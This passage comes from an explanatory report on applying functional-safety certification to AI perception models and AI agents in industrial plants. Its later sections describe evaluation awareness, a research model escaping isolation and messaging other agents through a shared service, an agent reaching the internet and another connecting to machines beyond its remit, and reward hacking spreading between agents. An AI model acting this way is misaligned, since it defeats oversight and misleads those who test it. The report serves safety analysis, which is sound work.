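The Czech company Invanta announced a SIL 1 certificate for NeuraSafe, a camera sensor that can stop a machine when a person enters a dangerous area, in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025). Brno Region describes the sensor as a camera with a neural network that analyses the scene, so the model commands the stop. In the announcement, Invanta doesn't name the certifier or explain whether the certificate covers the network's failures to detect a person.

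SIL 1 is harder to achieve here than at a gas plant. People enter the area often, so the high-demand limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour applies. If people enter ten times an hour and every miss counts as a dangerous failure, the network must miss no more than one entry in a million. Testers would need about three million entries without a miss to show this at 95% confidence.

Certifiers are still working out how to assess such models. exida's *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Services* describes a strategy under development for certifying "some ML models in some applications", and the scheme is not yet part of exida's accreditation. Jürgens (2026) reports in *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* that the TÜV companies' AI Lab was still developing test methods in June.

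Many safety-rated sensors avoid the problem by not recognising people at all. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) rates an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair at PL d and as SIL 2 capable. Its safety function is to detect people, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size in a protective zone. Testers can check this with objects of known size. SICK (2022) describes a PL c camera, intended for uses such as mobile robots, that measures distance by timing reflected light.

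SICK has a separate camera that uses AI to recognise people, and *SICK Unveils the Future of Intelligent People Detection* presents it as an aid to collision avoidance and monitoring. LUIS, a German manufacturer, has a certificate for its deep-learning camera under GS-Bau-70, a construction-industry test scheme that doesn't assign a SIL. A mobile robot could use an AI camera to slow down early near people and a distance sensor to stop regardless of the camera's output. The safety claim would then depend on the distance sensor.

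This arrangement can make machines stop or slow down more than necessary. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes AI perception as promising for factories, but identifies remaining technical and legal obstacles. The German research project safe.trAIn (2025) identifies obstacle detection in a natural environment as the key technical challenge for driverless trains. Driverless metros already run, but mostly on tracks closed off from people and traffic.

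None of these certificates limits how often a learned model misses when it alone decides whether to trip. The flame and gas detectors come closest, because a network is in the decision path of a device with a SIL 3 certificate. They are a precedent for admitting the leak camera, but not for allowing it one miss in 200.

### What retraining can change

Field data come from older versions of a system. The newest cars in the PARTS study were from model year 2023, but carmakers were already selling later ones when the study appeared in November 2025. AEB also performed differently across versions, reducing front-to-rear crashes by 45.5% in cars from 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% in those from 2021 to 2023.

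When a programmer changes one line of trip logic, a reviewer can often trace which outputs the change affects. Retraining a network may adjust millions of parameters at once, and the same parameters help process every image. Developers who add foggy clips to the training data can therefore unintentionally change how the network responds to steam.

Suppose the leak camera's developers do this, starting from the earlier breakdown by triggering condition.

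| Condition | Share of leaks | Old miss rate | New miss rate | Old contribution | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| Steam | 3% | 4% | 8% | 0.0012 | 0.0024 |
| All others | 95% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.0042 | 0.0050 |

The new version performs in fog as the developers wanted, but its total miss probability has risen to the full allowance of 0.005, leaving none of that allowance for unknown conditions.

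### Impact analysis, regression sets and version locking

IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before anyone modifies safety software. The analysis identifies which parts the change could affect and therefore which checks developers must repeat. For a retrained network, the only safe assumption is that every output could be affected. The analysis is still useful for the rest of the loop. If the camera, confirmation rule and valve stay the same, the evidence for them remains valid. If the new network takes longer to process each picture, developers must check the response time again.

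A regression set is a fixed collection of recordings that every new version has to process. It should include extra examples of rare triggering conditions such as steam. Suppose the set has 300 leaks in steam, of which the old version misses 12 and the new one misses 24. Comparing the versions clip by clip provides stronger evidence than comparing these totals. The new version detects two leaks that the old one missed, but misses 14 that the old one detected. If the two versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this unfavourable to the new version would have a probability of 0.2%.

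Version locking ensures that the plant runs exactly what the developers tested. They can calculate a short digital fingerprint that changes if any parameter in the network file does, and have the device check it at start-up. The lock should also cover the detection threshold, image processing and software libraries, because changes outside the network can alter behaviour too, as they did in the case behind Tesla's 2021 recall.

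Certificates for conventional devices already depend on controlling changes. TÜV Italia requires the manufacturer of a safety radar to report even small modifications. The certificate for the FL4000H has had three supplements since 2009. They made changes such as adding sensors for other products, updating the company's address and correcting a typing error in a failure rate, but none mentions a change to the network. A manufacturer that retrained its network every few months would need a much faster process.

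### Drift in a model that has not changed

A locked model can still become less reliable when its surroundings change. The gas plant may add a steam vent, start processing a different gas or move a camera. exida offers monitoring meant to detect changes in a model's performance before a failure. An input monitor could reveal a fading sensor or an unfamiliar background, but measuring how often the model misses leaks requires real leaks.

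The owner could stage gas releases to test the network, though these are poor at detecting small changes in its miss rate and useful mainly for large ones. If the team releases gas five times a month and the miss rate has risen tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%, the team has a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss within a year. But it would also have a 26% chance of seeing one if the rate had stayed at 0.5%, so a single miss should prompt an investigation but is not enough to conclude that the model has drifted.

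### Carrying evidence to the new version

Recordings are the easiest evidence to reuse. If testers kept the raw video of the original 598 leaks, they can run the new version on it overnight. The result counts as a new test, provided the leaks still represent the plant and the developers haven't used the clips for training or choosing between versions.

That second condition is hard to keep after several updates. If a team tries ten versions that are all exactly at the limit, and their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The team can plan for ten updates by lowering each test's chance of wrongly passing a bad version from 5% to 0.5%, which raises the requirement to 1,058 leaks without a miss. Developers must be told only whether a version passed, and the set must be retired after the first failure, because otherwise they could adapt the network to the test.

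The old version's record can also support a belief about the new one. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the old network misses at most one leak in 2,000, and estimates the probability that retraining preserved this performance. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a cautious starting belief that the new network meets the same limit, for use in the worst-case formula that Zhao and colleagues applied to self-driving cars.

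| Chance that retraining preserved the performance | Starting belief in the new version | Leaks without a miss for 95% confidence in 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 166 |
| 95% | 85.5% | 260 |
| 80% | 72% | 444 |
| 50% | 45% | 697 |

At 50%, an assessor would do better to ignore the inherited evidence and use the ordinary test of 598 leaks. An assessor who gives 95% needs a reason beyond the developers' confidence in their own update, such as a long series of earlier updates that later passed independent tests.

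Formal proofs can be simpler to renew. The old proof doesn't apply once the parameters change, but the specification can be reused. For a small network that combines readings from four gas detectors, a solver can check the new version against the same written properties, often within minutes.

The owner can also keep the old version running and let either version close the valve. The pair can't miss a leak that the old version detects, so the old limit on misses still holds even if the new version is bad. This works only if the new software can't slow down or interfere with the old. The pair also trips spuriously whenever either version does, so the arrangement doesn't help if the update was meant to reduce spurious trips.

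Running the new version without access to the valve is a safer way to measure how often it would trip the plant spuriously. If thirty plants ran it this way for a year with no spurious trip commands, the result would support an upper limit of about one per plant every ten years, at 95% confidence.

### Approving changes in advance

US medical-device law offers a way to avoid a full review for every update. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

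- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version, with acceptance criteria set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control them.

Even with an approved plan, a version that fails the agreed tests stays out of use, and a change outside the plan may need a new application. Under a related provision of the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

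A plan for the leak camera could permit retraining with new recordings of gases already on its list, while keeping the network's architecture and the camera model unchanged. It would require each new version to detect all of 1,058 unseen leaks, set a separate limit for each triggering condition, and require the old version to be kept ready to reinstall. The assessor would still have to judge whether the test leaks were representative of the plant, but could do so once for the whole series of updates.

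## What carries over to verifying AI agents

An AI agent is a model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as running a program, sending a message or changing a setting in a control system. Most current agents use a large language model, which generates text in response to written instructions. The leak camera's network gives one answer for each picture, and its answer has no effect on whether gas leaks. An agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal, and each step changes the situation it faces next.

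### Language models near industrial equipment

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most direct official advice on this subject. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the US and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

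The agencies warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and that it can produce plausible but false information. They conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. By "safety" they mean functional safety, so the advice covers a command to a shutdown valve.

The agencies' voluntary guidance is less clear about the leak camera's network. Language models are the only example in that sentence. Elsewhere, the agencies list small pre-trained models in local controllers among established or potential uses, for tasks such as detecting anomalies and maintaining a known safe state. They expect language models to be used mainly in business networks, possibly on data exported from the plant.

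Where AI does influence control, CISA and its partners recommend limiting what it can do without a person's involvement, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They advise owners to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and add the AI's new failure states to their safety procedures. They also warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills needed for manual operation, which may make it a weaker fallback than it seems.

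A year later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) named critical national infrastructure as one of the high-stakes settings where agents may work. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to catch an agent's mistakes and unauthorised actions, but warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

### An agent that adjusts a pressure setpoint

An agent can work near a hazard without making safety decisions. The pressure vessel in the earlier example is safe up to 50 bar and has a conventional trip at 47.8 bar. Suppose an agent reads production plans and electricity prices and adjusts the compressor's pressure setpoint a few times a day. It has no access to the trip, so it belongs at usage level C. All figures are illustrative.

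The hazardous event is a pressure above 50 bar, and the safe state is a stopped compressor with its supply valve closed. Engineers can define both without knowing anything about the agent. They can also set a numerical target, because for a trip that rarely has to act:

Hazardous events per year ≈ demands per year × PFD of the trip

| | Demands on the trip | Hazardous events, with a PFD of 0.005 |
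|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | One in 20 years | One in 4,000 years |
| With the agent | One in 2 years | One in 400 years |
| The owner's limit | One in 5 years | One in 1,000 years |

In this example, the agent raised the setpoint because the plant produces more when it runs close to the limit. Nothing has broken and the trip works as well as before, but the vessel now exceeds its safe pressure ten times as often. To stay within the owner's limit, the total from all causes must be at most 0.2 demands a year. Other causes account for 0.05, which leaves 0.15 for the agent, or about one demand every seven years. Twenty plant-years without a demand caused by the agent would support a rate of at most 0.15 a year at 95% confidence, and ten plants could collect them in two years.

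This target is much easier to meet than the leak camera's, because the agent may choose a poor setpoint every day as long as the pressure stays below 47.8 bar. The owner can make it easier still by having the ordinary controller reject any setpoint above 43 bar.

The calculation covers only one hazard, though. If the agent can also open a drain valve, it could release gas at 40 bar and the pressure trip would do nothing. Each extra tool needs its own hazard analysis, and possibly its own trip.

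### Open-ended tasks and unfinished work

Many agents can cause harm in more ways than anyone could list. For example, if a company asks an agent to reduce its data storage costs, the agent might delete the only copy of a maintenance record, or move confidential files to a cheaper server that anyone can read.

Engineers can partly avoid this problem by analysing an agent's tools instead of its task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which the institute gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people outside the exercise. An analyst could have identified the internet connection as the hazard without predicting what the agents would do with it.

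The safe state is harder to define for an AI agent. An agent that stops while moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither. An agent that stops halfway through a plant start-up may leave open a valve that its next step would have closed.

One remedy is to divide the work into stages that each end where stopping is safe, and to have the tools enforce the divisions. This is practical for a start-up procedure with 20 known steps. If the agent makes up the steps as it goes, each new plan needs to be checked for safe stopping points. With thousands of plans a day, the checker would probably be another language model.

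### Tests that an agent may recognise

Developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Testing can account for this, because the earlier formula for a network's failure probability still works if each input's frequency is multiplied by the chance that the model gets that input wrong.

The frequencies themselves are a bigger problem. Leaks at a gas plant are equally common whichever camera watches for them, but an agent helps create its own inputs. If it keeps the vessel at 46 bar, it will have to deal with pressure surges that would be harmless at 42 bar. Each version therefore has its own operational profile, which developers can't fully know before deployment.

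An agent may also recognise that it is in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that leading models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason strategically about how to respond. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in a test and behave differently in use.

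A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. If it does, the effect on the numbers can be large. Suppose an agent causes harm in 1% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 96% of test tasks and in no real ones. The measured rate is then:

0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004

The failure rate measured in tests is 25 times lower than the agent's actual rate. If the limit is 0.005, the agent causes harm twice as often as allowed, yet it has a 79% chance of completing 598 test tasks without a failure. An agent with the same actual failure rate that couldn't recognise tests would have a 0.2% chance. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

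More realistic tests should help, since inconsistent data or tool responses can show an agent that it is being tested. A plant owner could connect the agent to live data and discard its commands, as with a new version of the leak camera, but this works less well for an agent. The camera's pictures are the same whether or not its output reaches the valve, but an agent that lowers the setpoint and sees no change in pressure could detect the test within minutes. The owner could instead have an operator approve each command before it is carried out. The plant would then respond normally, but the trial would show only how the agent behaves under supervision.

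### Keeping the trip out of the agent's reach

The trip's PFD remains valid only if the agent can't affect the trip. The obvious precaution is to deny it access to the trip's setpoint, logic and bypass switches, but it could still affect the trip indirectly. For example, if the agent also schedules maintenance, it could postpone the shutdown valve's yearly proof test by a year to avoid lost production. This would double the valve's contribution to the PFD from 0.0044 to 0.0088 without any change to the trip's settings or logic.

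CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no standing access to the plant. This suits an agent that only gives advice. An agent that adjusts setpoints needs access, but the owner can restrict that access to one number within fixed limits.

Shared services can defeat this kind of separation. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI research model got around its isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the model wrote files to an internal service for distributing software packages. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used those files to exchange messages, and the model reached the internet through the same service.

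Here one shared component defeated two barriers, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A common-cause analysis could have found it. But the usual way of estimating the probability of such failures assumes that causes such as corrosion or flooding occur independently of where the weaknesses are. A capable agent can try many routes until one works, so a barrier's past failure rate may greatly understate how often it will fail against such an agent.

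### Errors that related models share

Many agents have no conventional trip as a backup. Instead, one advanced AI agent typically monitors another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The monitor reviews the agent's actions and the text in which it plans them. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are declining, some faster than they had expected. The monitor is also likely to share some of the agent's errors.

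Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Question set | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
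| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. An owner who chooses the two most accurate models may therefore get a pair whose errors overlap more than average.

These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not joint failure rates. They would also mean little for a monitor that only decides whether to stop an agent, since two monitors that both fail to stop it have always made the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) has a more useful count. All 37 models in the study got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Even if every model had been wrong 80% of the time, independent errors would have produced only about three such questions. The models are old and some of the questions may have wrong answer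 keys, but neither is likely to explain the whole difference.

Voting doesn't remove errors that language models share, either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which one. A shutdown system avoids this problem if any one channel can trip it.

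Kim and colleagues also used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from the same company as the grader. A monitor that reviews an agent's work may likewise approve mistakes it would make itself, so its approval is weak evidence until somebody has compared its judgements with known answers.

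### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that can see one another's work can also spread failures to one another. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the only way to pass it was to write code that fooled it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

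In most of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
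| A cheat that an AI reviewer had examined and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences are a serious problem for anyone who tests agents one at a time. An owner who measured 7% and then put the same model into a team could see almost every agent cheat after one accepted example.

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could copy it. By contrast, a gas detector that rejects a bad reading doesn't make other detectors more likely to produce one. Hiding rejected work from other agents might prevent some of the copying, but any cheat the reviewer wrongly accepted would still be visible.

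Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent planted to cheat. Every agent could see the unlabelled previous work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, it reached only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, cheating did carry over to the next problem within a single conversation, but it largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

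The results varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems and Vaid inserted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages can't predict how often agents at a plant would copy one another's mistakes. But the results show that an assessor should test agents in the groups they will work in, with the shared records they will use.

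### Halt mechanisms and safety cases at AI developers

AI developers have begun to build something like shutdown loops for their own agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, with different safeguards at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Monitoring acts as the sensor, and Control Room, a central system that can cut off a model's output, acts as the final element.

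OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a halt time of at most 35 seconds after a decision to intervene. If Control Room goes down, model output stops too, much as a spring closes a valve when the power fails. 日本時事新聞 reports that the halt also works on the computers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher's program having a stop function.

The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the loop. On 20 September, an agent in training used a fault in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff did not stop the job for another two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the slowest step for that type of event only.

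Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on the hazard. The pressure in the example vessel can rise by 7 bar in that time, so a halt that slow could not replace the trip. Cutting off a model's output also does not necessarily stop a program that the model has already started. Stopping a research job is usually safe and loses only time and computing power, but stopping an agent halfway through a customer's work may leave steps unfinished, which is the problem described above.

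In September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) relates the company's risk assessments and incident response to requirements in California and the EU.

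OpenAI's reviews are less independent than certification under IEC 61508. An internal advisory group can examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside organisations test the most capable models, but OpenAI doesn't need a certificate from them to release a model.

### Re-assessing an agent after a change

An agent can change without any retraining. Its owner may edit the instructions, add a tool or connect it to a different record of past work, and its supplier may replace the model behind it. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single sentence explaining that the system accepts code passing the visible tests was enough to produce cheating. Agents working alone with that sentence and an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents with an empty record and without the sentence. The instructions therefore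 belong under version control with the model, and an edit to them needs an impact analysis.

Developers already use a form of regression testing. After one of its agents had taken unwanted actions inside the company, OpenAI added a monitoring system and replayed a small set of the situations in which this had happened. The new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one of those, the agent noticed that a resource was missing and, without good reason, connected to other running machines assigned to the same employee. It also tried and failed to connect to other employees' machines. Replaying known failures is a sensible minimum, but it can't reveal new kinds of failure.

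AISI's response to its own incident was closer to the practice in a process plant. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and committed to tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of its test design before restarting them. It resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, after making the changes. OpenAI likewise stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated the chatbot incident, and added blocks at two independent layers.

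A failure-rate claim is harder to renew. The 20 plant-years for the compressor agent apply to one model with one set of instructions and tools. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, ten plants will collect only five plant-years before the count must restart. The owner would need 40 plants, a contract that keeps the old model available, or a good reason to carry over some of the earlier evidence.

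### Whether the numbers would help or mislead

Supporters of functional safety can argue that most of what it requires doesn't depend on knowing a failure rate. Somebody has to write down the worst event, decide who or what will stop it, keep that protection separate, and set conditions for restarting after an incident. This work would be useful even for an agent whose reliability nobody can measure.

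Sceptics can reply that adopting the discipline would also bring in its numbers, which would give false confidence. A claim of "SIL 2" for an agent would suggest evidence like that for a valve, but the measured rate would come from tests that the agent may recognise and situations that its next version may not face. Using a related model to check the agent would also tend to hide errors. Apollo Research adds that outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify rigorous safety claims unless developers give them deeper access to the models.

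The sceptics are right to doubt that an AI agent itself can be given a safety integrity level (SIL). Testing can still show that an agent is unsafe, for example if it causes harm in three of 100 test tasks. A clean record is weaker evidence, because the agent may have behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

The numbers for the trip are much safer to use, because they count physical events. Whether the pressure reached 47.8 bar doesn't depend on what the agent inferred about its situation. If the agent keeps to its limit of 0.15 demands per plant per year, ten plants together have only about a 2% chance of seeing five or more in a year, so an owner who sees five should take the agent out of service.
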